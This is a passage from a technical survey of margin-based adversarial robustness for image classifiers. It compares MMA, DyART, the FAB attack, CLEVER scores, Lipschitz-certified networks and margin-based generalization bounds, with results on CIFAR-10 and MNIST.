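2. Search by bisection along the line from the image through the PGD result, stretching or shrinking the perturbation until it lands on the boundary. Store its length for the next epoch.
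3. Ignore images whose distance is greater than d_max.
4. Update the weights to lower cross-entropy at the remaining boundary points, with a weight of 2/3, and at the original images, with a weight of 1/3.

Each image therefore has its own perturbation size, which changes as the network trains. Ordinary adversarial training uses one size for all images.

The search usually returns a boundary point that is not the nearest one, so its distance is only an upper bound on the margin, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes for attacks of this kind. The weight update is still useful at such a point because raising the gap there pushes the boundary away along the line the search followed, though perhaps not along the shortest path.

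To make training more stable, Ding and colleagues define the boundary with a soft gap, which replaces the highest wrong logit with $\ln \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$. The soft gap is zero exactly where the network gives the true class a probability of one half. Cross-entropy there is ln 2, and its weight gradient is half that of the negative soft gap. MMA thus multiplies the gap's gradient by one half at every boundary point, whereas the exact formula divides it by the slope. For two images with slopes of 2 and 0.5, the exact gradient gives the second image four times the weight of the first. For this reason, Xu and colleagues object that MMA doesn't follow the true margin gradient.

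The cross-entropy on the original images also helps the search. Without it, the loss was so flat around the images that PGD often failed. With d_max at 32/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained without this term classified 53.7% of test images correctly under white-box PGD at 8/255, but only 46.3% when Ding and colleagues added attacks prepared on other networks. This gap of 7.4 percentage points is a symptom of gradient masking, and adding the term reduced it to 3.0 points. A gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, so any remaining masking was probably mild.

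### What ordinary adversarial training does to the margin

Adversarial training with a fixed limit ε raises the smallest logit gap within distance ε of the image. Ding and colleagues show that its effect on the margin depends on whether ε is smaller or larger than the margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and ε is 0.3. The smallest gap within a distance of 0.3 is still positive, say 0.4. Training increases the distance at which the gap first falls to 0.4. The gap must pass 0.4 before it reaches zero, so this distance is a lower bound on the margin.

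If ε is larger than the margin, the smallest gap is negative, and the distance at which the gap first falls to that value is an upper bound on the margin. Raising this bound does not necessarily raise the margin. Suppose ε is 1 and the gap after a step of length t towards the boundary is 1 − 2t. Then the margin is 0.5 and the gap at t = 1 is −1. An update that changes the gap to 0.4 − t raises its value at t = 1 to −0.6, which is an improvement under the adversarial training objective, but lowers the margin to 0.4.

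This suggests starting with a small ε and increasing it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ε fixed at 24/255 failed, with an accuracy of 10.9% on unperturbed images. When Ding and colleagues increased ε gradually over 50 epochs, accuracy reached 58.4%.

They also tracked the l2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 with adversarial training at ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% for MMA with d_max = 3. They conclude that adversarial training gives up on hard images. But they define the margin of a misclassified image as zero, and the adversarially trained network misclassified 34.8% of a sample of test images, compared with 18.8% for the MMA network. Much of the difference in margins may therefore be due to accuracy, and a smaller ε would have made the comparison fairer.

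### MMA's results

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for l-infinity perturbations. All the networks are WideResNet-28-4s except the TRADES network, which Ding and colleagues downloaded. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a set of repeated PGD runs and attacks transferred from other networks.

| Training | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
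|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to d_max than adversarial training is to ε. Adversarial training lost 16 percentage points of ordinary accuracy when ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, while MMA lost only 4 when d_max nearly tripled. At 8/255, however, MMA was barely ahead of well-tuned adversarial training and clearly behind TRADES.

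The l2 results on CIFAR-10 are similar. Ding and colleagues measured distances on 1,000 test images with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The average distance was 0.09 for an ordinary network, 1.01 for adversarial training with ε = 1, and 1.03 for MMA with d_max = 2. The last two both had about 84% accuracy.

On MNIST, MMA did best in l2. With d_max = 6, it reached an average distance of 2.76 and an accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 2.53 and 91.8% for adversarial training with ε = 4. In l-infinity, adversarial training with a gradually increasing limit did slightly better than MMA (87.3% against 85.2% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.4), so choosing a separate perturbation size for each image brought no benefit there.

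### How fast the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues use the exact gradient to examine training as well as to train. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin grows. If the weights are changing at the rate θ′, the speed is

$$s(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(\hat{x},\theta) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x g(\hat{x},\theta)\|_q}.$$

A negative speed means the boundary is approaching the image. θ′ can come from any training method, so we can use the speed to test whether a method does what its designers intended.

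They applied it to one step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, starting from two partly trained ResNet-18s. The first had ordinary training and no robustness, and the second already had a robust accuracy of 42%. After the step, 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 were closer to the boundary in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update was computed on those same images.

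Such conflicts arise because all the images share the network's parameters. Suppose the margin gradients of images A and B are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A step along their sum, (−1, 1), changes A's margin at a rate of −1 and B's at a rate of 3, so the average margin rises but A's falls. If A has 2.2 times the weight of B in the loss, the step is (0.2, 1), and both margins rise. Giving more weight to images with small margins can therefore keep those margins from falling.

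### DyART

Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, adds a cost on the margin to ordinary cross-entropy. For an image with margin R, the cost is

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R} \;\text{ if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of this cost with respect to the network's parameters is the exact margin gradient times $-e^{-\alpha R}$, so smaller margins get more weight. The threshold r₀ excludes images that are already far enough from the boundary.

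DyART also uses a soft boundary, with a temperature β:

$$g_{\text{soft}}(x) = z_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\beta z_j(x)}.$$

The soft gap is never larger than the real one, so the soft boundary is never farther from the image than the real boundary. The two gaps differ by at most ln(K − 1)/β for K classes. With ten classes, this bound is 0.44 for DyART, which uses β = 5, and 2.2 for MMA, whose soft gap corresponds to β = 1. Searching for the soft boundary also takes less computation, because each step needs one gradient instead of one per class.

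### Finding the nearest point with FAB

DyART finds its boundary points with an adapted version of FAB, an attack that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed to fix DeepFool's main weakness. DeepFool heads for the boundary from wherever it is, with nothing to keep it close to the original image. Each iteration of FAB works as follows:

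1. Linearize the gaps at the current point and choose the class whose flat boundary is nearest.
2. Find the nearest point on that flat boundary to the current point, and also the nearest point to the original image, keeping all intensities within their limits.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, usually with a slight overshoot. The second point pulls the search towards the original image.
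4. If the label has changed, record the point, then go 10% of the way back to the original image and continue.

FAB ends with a short search along the line to the original image, which brings the best point closer to the boundary. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the result, so inflated logits can't stall FAB as they can stall PGD.

On the elliptical boundary from the previous section, DeepFool stopped after one step of 0.416, and backing up along the same line reduced the distance to 0.298, while the true distance was 0.274. FAB starts with the same step. With the weight of the second point capped at 0.1 and no overshoot, its next three adversarial points are at distances of 0.306, 0.298 and 0.293, and further iterations approach the true minimum.

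On real networks, Xu and colleagues checked whether the point FAB finds could be a nearest boundary point. In l-infinity, the gap at such a point must have zero derivative with respect to any intensity that has changed by less than the maximum. Otherwise, changing that intensity further would lower the gap without increasing the distance. With 100 iterations, about 85% of the points passed an approximate version of this test and two others. With 20 iterations, hardly any passed the zero-derivative test. DyART uses 20 iterations in training and drops that test, so it applies an exact formula at points that are often not the nearest.

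The search is also slow. A ResNet-18 training step took 1,171 milliseconds with 20 search iterations, compared with 531 for adversarial training and 46 for ordinary training.

### DyART's results

The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results, for a WideResNet-28-10 trained without extra data and evaluated with AutoAttack under l-infinity perturbations. Xu and colleagues tuned every method for robust accuracy at 8/255.

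| Training | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, DyART's robust accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training and 0.4 higher than that of TRADES, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.19. Its ordinary accuracy is also 2.6 points higher than that of TRADES. The gains are real but small for a method that takes more than twice as long per step.

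MMA did much worse than adversarial training here, although the two were about equal at 8/255 in the tests by Ding and colleagues. This comparison uses a wider network, a stronger attack and newer training techniques such as weight averaging, and these differences may have favored adversarial training. MMA's result shows that differentiating the margin at the boundary isn't enough by itself to match adversarial training. DyART differs from MMA in its search, its sharper soft boundary and its division by the slope, but Xu and colleagues don't test these differences one at a time. MMA's higher threshold of 32/255 probably isn't the cause of its poor result, because DyART reached 53.50% with the same threshold.

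DyART reduced the conflicts between images. In the network with ordinary pretraining, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% for adversarial training. But the exponential form of the loss probably contributed little to the robustness. With the main settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the weight falls only from 1 on the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold. Setting α to zero, which gives all these images equal weight, produced a robust accuracy of 54.78% at 8/255, nearly the same as the 54.69% in the table. The exponential made a large difference in the MNIST tests by Yan and colleagues, but their linear penalty had no threshold to exclude distant images.

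The threshold r₀ matters more. With equal weights, raising it from 16/255 to 20/255 increased robust accuracy at 16/255 from 21.55% to 24.80% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.10% to 82.23%.

Extra data helped far more than any of these choices. When Xu and colleagues added 10 million images from a generative model, the same architecture reached 93.69% accuracy on unperturbed images and 63.89% under AutoAttack at 8/255. They don't report other methods with the same data, so this result is weak evidence about the loss itself.

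### Later work

In 2025, Brooks and colleagues compared DyART with the one-step loss component by component. Two methods from 2026 share some of the aims of MMA and DyART but don't search for the nearest boundary point.

Like the work on boundary speed, *ExGrad* (2026) starts from the observation that an update can lower its own loss and still shrink the margins of some adversarial examples. The method measures this effect instead of deriving it from a formula. For each batch, it takes a small trial step along each of three candidate gradients, records how the classification margin on adversarial examples changes, and restores the weights. It then combines the candidates into a single update. This avoids differentiating through the attack, but it measures a change in class scores, which need not match a change in distance.

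*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives each image its own perturbation limit, as MMA does, but ranks the images by the network's confidence to set the limits. Ranking takes almost no computation, whereas MMA has to run a search on every image. But confidence depends on the logit gap, which can be large even when an image is close to the boundary.

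## When is an estimated radius a guarantee?

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, the linearized margin gives an estimate, and only a proof gives a lower bound. The formula for the linearized margin gives a lower bound if the denominator is changed from the gradient norm at the input to the largest gradient norm near it.

### The largest gradient in a ball

Hein and Andriushchenko proved this in 2017 for classifiers with continuously differentiable logits. Let $g_j$ be the logit gap between the predicted class and class j, and let $L_j(R)$ be the largest dual norm of its gradient within distance R of the input x:

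$$L_j(R) = \max_{\|y - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q.$$

Then no perturbation shorter than

$$\alpha = \max_{R > 0} \, \min\left\{ R,\; \min_{j} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)} \right\}$$

can change the prediction.

The proof is short. Fix R and take any perturbation δ of length at most R. The change in the gap is the sum of its small changes along the straight path from x to x + δ:

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g_j(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt.$$

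The whole path lies inside the ball, so by Hölder's inequality the integrand is never below $-L_j(R)\,\|\delta\|_p$. Therefore

$$g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j(R)\,\|\delta\|_p,$$

which is positive as long as δ is shorter than $g_j(x)/L_j(R)$. The argument covers only perturbations inside the ball, so the guarantee can't exceed R. It holds for every R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

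For the earlier circular boundary, with gap $1 - \|x\|_2^2$, a point at radius 0.5 has a gap of 0.75 and a gradient norm of 1. Its linearized margin is therefore 0.75, although its true distance to the boundary is 0.5. The largest gradient norm within distance R of the point is 1 + 2R.

| R | Largest gradient norm | Gap divided by norm | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
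| 0.411 | 1.82 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best guarantee is 0.411. It is smaller than the true distance of 0.5 because it assumes that the gap falls at the steepest rate in the ball all the way to the boundary. On the shortest path, the gradient norm rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5, so the gap of 0.75 reaches zero at a distance of 0.75/1.5 = 0.5.

The guarantee also resists the shelf from earlier, where one ReLU made the gap nearly flat around the training point. The linearized margin there was 9.1 and the true distance 1. Any ball with a radius above 0.1 includes points where the slope is 1, so the guarantee is 0.91/1 = 0.91. Without the shelf it would be 1. Building the shelf therefore raises the linearized margin ninefold but slightly lowers the guarantee. (The theorem as stated excludes ReLUs, but a later extension covers them.)

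### Computing the bound

The largest gradient norm in the ball is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for networks with one hidden layer of softplus units. In an l2 ball of radius R, the input to a unit with weights u can change by at most R times the length of u, which limits the unit's derivative from above and below. Combining the worst cases for every pair of units gives an upper bound on the gradient norm. In deeper networks, the same technique has to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows rapidly.

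A simpler option is a global Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope everywhere and is computed only once. But a good classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, and a global constant reflects the sharp changes even for inputs far from them. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the global constant always gave smaller guaranteed radii, on average between 13% and 69% of the local ones, depending on the dataset and training method.

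### The cross-Lipschitz regularizer

To make the guarantees larger, Hein and Andriushchenko add a multiple of the following penalty to cross-entropy, for n training points and K classes:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{nK^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{l,m=1}^{K} \|\nabla z_l(x_i) - \nabla z_m(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

The penalty uses gradients only at the training points, while the theorem uses the largest gradient in a ball around the input. As with the linearized margin, training could in principle lower the penalty by flattening the network's outputs only very close to the training points. But Hein and Andriushchenko then computed the guarantee for the trained network, and such flattening would not have raised it.

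With one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the penalty gave larger guarantees and attack distances on MNIST than weight decay or dropout, with similar or better test error. For one picture of a "1", the perturbation needed to change the prediction had an l2 length of 2.6 with the penalty, 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. With the penalty, the perturbed digit looked like something between a "1" and an "8". On CIFAR-10 the test errors were good, but the guarantees did not clearly improve. On German traffic signs, dropout was considerably more accurate and had similar attack distances.

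Hein and Andriushchenko also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The penalty made the attack distances two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but accuracy was slightly worse and training took ten times as long. They had no useful lower bound for a network this deep, so the experiment shows only that their attack had to use larger perturbations.

### CLEVER: sampling the gradients

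Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to ReLU networks and proposed estimating the largest gradient norm from samples. Their score, CLEVER, works for any network that allows gradient computations. For one image and one wrong class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, and compute the norm of the gap's gradient at each.
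2. Keep the largest of these norms.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a probability distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint as the largest norm in the ball.
5. Divide the logit gap by this endpoint. The score is the result, or 5 if the result is larger.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory. If the rescaled maxima of large samples converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The gradient norm of a Lipschitz function is bounded, so Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper endpoint. A statistical test showed no significant misfit for at least 93% of the images in every setting.

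The full procedure computes 512,000 gradients per image and class. For Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, this takes about 74 minutes at the reported 8.9 seconds per batch of 1,024. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful perturbation. The score exceeded that size for at most 4% of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. On Inception-v3, it exceeded the l2 distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 15 to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues describe the differences as fairly small. Some of the averages on smaller networks are further off.

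| Network | Target class | Carlini–Wagner distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLUs | Least likely | 2.35 | 3.31 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Runner-up | 0.19 | 0.12 |

In the first three rows, the average score is larger than the average size of perturbations that had already succeeded on the same images.

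One possible reason is that in 3,072 dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface. Fewer than one in a trillion points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 are within 4.95 of the centre. The samples for a CIFAR-10 image therefore provide almost no information about the region between the image and a boundary 0.2 away. If the gap is steepest there, the fitted distribution cannot capture it, however well it fits the samples.

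### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018) responded to CLEVER in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example is a network that receives a very high CLEVER score without being robust.

Take any network that small perturbations can fool, and round each intensity before the network sees it:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}.$$

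The function h leaves 8-bit images unchanged, so the network's predictions on ordinary images stay the same. But h is a step function, so the gradient at a random point is almost surely zero. CLEVER then finds a largest gradient norm of zero and gives the highest possible score, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

The theorem requires a Lipschitz function, so Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp. A sample reveals the large gradient if even one of its intensities lands on a ramp. For a 99% chance that all 512,000 samples miss every ramp on CIFAR-10, the ramps can cover only about six trillionths of each intensity's range. The example proves that no fixed number of samples is enough for every Lipschitz function, but a network is unlikely to learn this shape.

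Goodfellow's other argument concerns ordinary networks. Because computers round numbers, a saturated sigmoid unit can have a computed gradient of exactly zero even though its true gradient is positive. CLEVER can't detect this, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

### The reply, and what survives it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for people who know how their network processes its input. These users can keep the rounding step when computing outputs but treat it as the identity when computing gradients. When Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients did not inflate the scores. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 after reducing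 the colours to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 after JPEG compression.

They also argued that CLEVER avoids saturation at the output by using logits, and that random samples usually fall outside a flat region around the data point. The second point is correct for the shelf, where most points in a ball of radius 0.91 have the full slope of 1. Sampling would therefore find the slope that a single gradient at the training point misses, so a flat region is less likely to distort CLEVER's estimate than the linearized margin.

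The reply resolves the staircase example only if the evaluator knows the staircase is there. It doesn't help when the masking comes from the trained weights, for example through saturated hidden units, because there is no separate layer to replace. Replacing a layer's gradient also means sampling from a different function than the one the theorem describes. Most importantly, the reply doesn't address Goodfellow's main point, which the scores on Inception-v3 and the one-layer networks confirm even though those networks' gradients weren't deliberately masked. CLEVER can be useful for comparing networks, but the radius it estimates is not a guarantee.

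In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. An adversarial example made with a perturbation of length ε lies within ε of the boundary, so a valid Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound on its logit gap. Rejecting every input whose gap is below that bound provably catches all such examples. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they had only a local estimate of the constant. The detectors rejected every successful attack in the tests, but the estimate was large enough for the proof to cover only 62 to 82% of them.

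### Training for a provable radius

A provable Lipschitz constant makes certification easy. If a change of length ε can move the vector of logits by at most Lε in l2, it can change the gap between two of them by at most √2 Lε. The prediction therefore can't change within a distance of

$$\frac{z_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship to certify and train networks. To aim for a certified radius c, training adds √2 Lc to every wrong logit before computing the loss. With L = 10 and c = 0.1, this adds 1.41, so a true class that leads by 1 trails by 0.41 when the loss is computed. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies L by ten. Tsuzuku and colleagues reported non-trivial guarantees even for large networks.

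L must be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to compute exactly, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants, which can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. This error can multiply with each additional layer.

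Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get much tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant by accounting for how the layers interact. They describe each activation function by limits on its slope, then use semidefinite programming to find the smallest constant consistent with those limits. On MNIST networks, the result nearly matched the true constant. The most accurate version is impractical for large networks. Even a tight bound gives a small certified radius if the network's margins are small.

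Another approach for ReLU networks is to enlarge the linear regions around the training points. After training with the regularizer from *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, separate verification methods, especially an exact combinatorial solver, certified noticeably more robustness. Training for a simple bound can therefore also make a network easier to verify with stronger methods.

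### Networks whose gradient has length one

Instead of measuring the Lipschitz constant after training, one can build the network so that it is 1. An orthogonal matrix preserves all l2 distances, so its constant is 1, and so is the product for any number of orthogonal layers. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep a weight matrix orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform, for instance, turns any square matrix B whose transpose is −B into the orthogonal matrix

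$$\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}B\right)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{2}B\right)^{-1}.$$

The choice of activation function also matters. A ReLU never increases distances, but it sets part of the gradient to zero, so the gap may change more slowly than the limit allows. An absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it preserves the gradient's length.

In the ideal case, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the logit gap g between two classes has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. The gap can't fall faster than 1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is at least g away. A path that follows the gradient downhill reaches the boundary after a length of g, provided that the gradient exists along the way, so the boundary is also at most g away. The logit gap therefore equals the distance to the boundary, as it does for the function $1 - \|x\|_2$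 from the circle example. The linearized margin, the certified radius and the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation are then all the same number.

In such a network, an ordinary hinge loss on the logit gap is already a distance-to-boundary loss. It needs no estimated denominator or stop-gradient, and the gap cannot be raised by scaling the logits. However, the gradient must have norm 1 all the way between the data and the boundary, not just at the training points. If the norm is below 1 in places, the gap underestimates the distance but is still a valid lower bound.

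The main drawback is that each layer is limited in what it can do. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. The LipNeXt architecture therefore replaces convolutions with shifts and combines the channels using orthogonal matrices. Training updates these matrices by small rotations, which need at most five extra matrix multiplications each, and corrects accumulated rounding errors once per epoch. This made it possible to train networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier certified networks had at most 32 million.

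### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy is at least this share and at most the accuracy measured under attack. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong prediction can also have a large certified radius, so the measure also requires the prediction to be correct.

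Researchers often test certified CIFAR-10 networks at an l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports 64.3% certified accuracy at this radius, with 74% accuracy on unperturbed images. Training the same kind of network for accuracy instead gave 91.5% on unperturbed images and 0% certified accuracy. The formula with √2 implies that no image this second network classified correctly had a logit gap above 0.2. Certificates take little compute when the Lipschitz constant is 1, but training still needs a loss that produces large logit gaps.

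In January 2026, LipNeXt set new best results on CIFAR-10 for both ordinary and certified accuracy. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks, and its results kept improving as the networks grew. More data also helps. An earlier method used 4.5 million images for its CIFAR-10 results, while the original training set has 50,000.

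The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. Each prediction also takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the network, compared with one for a Lipschitz network.

Certified accuracy at 36/255 in l2 isn't comparable with AutoAttack results at 8/255 in l-infinity, and the larger number doesn't mean a stronger guarantee. An l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, allows a change of 36 of the 255 steps in one intensity, or 0.65 of a step in each of the 3,072 intensities. The l-infinity limit allows l2 lengths of up to 1.74. The certified radius is also small compared with the distances that attacks find on adversarially trained networks. Ding and colleagues measured an average l2 distance of 1.01 for such a network, about seven times the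 radius at which these certificates are usually reported.

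## Do larger margins help with wrong labels or few examples?

A certified radius guarantees the prediction at a single input. Large margins on the training set might also lower the error on new inputs, especially when the training set is small or partly mislabelled. Elsayed and colleagues designed their loss for both cases.

### How a margin limits the test error

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved a link between margins and test error. Suppose the network's prediction stays constant within a distance γ of every training input. The argument then has three steps:

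1. Divide the input space into cells so small that no two points in a cell are more than γ apart, and pair each cell with each possible label. Let K be the number of pairs.
2. If a new example shares a cell and a label with a training example, the network gives both the same prediction, so it is right about both or wrong about both.
3. The error on new examples can therefore differ from the training error only because the K pairs hold different shares of the training set than of the data in general. A standard inequality for random counts limits this difference.

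With n training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A larger margin allows larger cells, so K falls and the bound tightens. If some training inputs lack the margin, the bound rises by their share of the training set. The margin in this theorem is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, even if the prediction differs from the label. A network can therefore have the required margin without fitting wrong labels.

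### Why the bound is loose for images

With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 0.1 only if K is at most 428. With ten classes, that allows 42 cells for the whole input space.

Covering the interval from 0 to 1 with cells of width 0.1 takes 10 cells. Covering all possible MNIST images the same way, with distances in l-infinity, takes $10^{784}$. Doubling the margin divides that number by $2^{784}$ but still leaves about $10^{548}$ cells. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) likewise describes bounds of this type as generally not tight, because the number of cells can be large.

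Most of those cells contain no real images. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, therefore replaced K with the number T of cells that contain training data, leaving K only inside a logarithm. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the excess test error is

$$(\sqrt{2}+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}.$$

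This is an enormous improvement, but the bound is still too loose to be useful for MNIST with cells of width 0.1. Ten classes need at least ten occupied cells, and even T = 10 gives a bound of 1.9, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Kawaguchi and colleagues also projected the images onto a few random directions, which left 100 cells, fewer than 30 of them occupied. But two images in the same projected cell can be far apart in the original space, so a large margin no longer guarantees that they get the same prediction.

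### A bound from the Jacobian

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, apply the theorem to deep networks. They assume the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in the input space, so the number of cells scales as $\gamma^{-k}$ and the bound as $\gamma^{-k/2}$. Doubling the margin then halves the bound for k = 2 and divides it by 32 for k = 10.

The bound is still useful only for very small k. If a surface needs $10^k$ cells and there are ten classes and 60,000 images, the bound without the small term in δ is 0.15 for k = 2, 0.48 for k = 3 and 1.5 for k = 4.

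The theorem needs a lower limit on the true margin, which they derive from the Jacobian J of the network's outputs. Corrected for a constant, their result is

$$d(x) \ge \frac{\min_{j\neq y}\,(z_y(x)-z_j(x))}{\sqrt{2}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le d(x)}\|J(x')\|_2},$$

where $\|J\|_2$ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The published version has √2 in the numerator, which makes the limit twice as large. That can't be right: for a network with the two outputs x and −x, it gives 2x, while the true distance to the boundary is x.

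This bound does not automatically grow with depth, unlike bounds that multiply the norms of all the layers. Sokolić and colleagues tested this on 5,000 MNIST images, using networks whose weight matrices had rows of length one. Deeper and wider networks were more accurate on test images, whereas bounds based on products of norms predict the opposite. The largest Jacobian norm at the training images fell with depth, which supports their explanation, but it rose at the test images. The theorem also depends on the norm throughout a neighbourhood, which values at the training images alone can't determine.

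### Training on few images

Based on the same analysis, Sokolić and colleagues penalized the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training images, much as Jakubovitz and Giryes did later. The table gives the test accuracy of convolutional networks. The baseline used weight decay on MNIST and batch normalization on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Training images | Baseline | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
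| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 97.59% | 98.20% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 76.35% | 80.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% |

The gains were largest with the fewest images, but on pictures of hand gestures this held only for people who also appeared in the training set. For them, the penalty added 2.2 percentage points with 2,000 training images and 0.4 points with 50,000. For people the network had never seen, it added 1.1 points with 2,000 images and 1.7 points with 50,000. The theorem doesn't cover unseen people, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

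Elsayed and colleagues tested their one-step loss on much smaller sets. Their smallest MNIST set had 68 images, about seven per digit, and on it the all-layer l-infinity model was about 3.7 points more accurate than cross-entropy. The all-layer models also beat a published active-learning method, which chooses the images to label instead of drawing them at random. On CIFAR-10, the l1 model gained 2.5 points with either 5% or 1% of the training data (2,250 or 450 images). These networks also trained on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images, which may have reduced the gain from the margin loss.

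Yan and colleagues trained a fully connected network on random MNIST subsets of 5,000 to 60,000 images. With their DeepFool-based regularizer, the network reached a test error of 1.54% on 20,000 images, slightly better than the 1.81% it reached with cross-entropy on all 60,000. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.04 and 0.05 points. Sokolić and colleagues found a similar result with a four-layer fully connected network, which did as well with 20,000 images and the Jacobian penalty as with 50,000 images and weight decay.

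### Training on wrong labels

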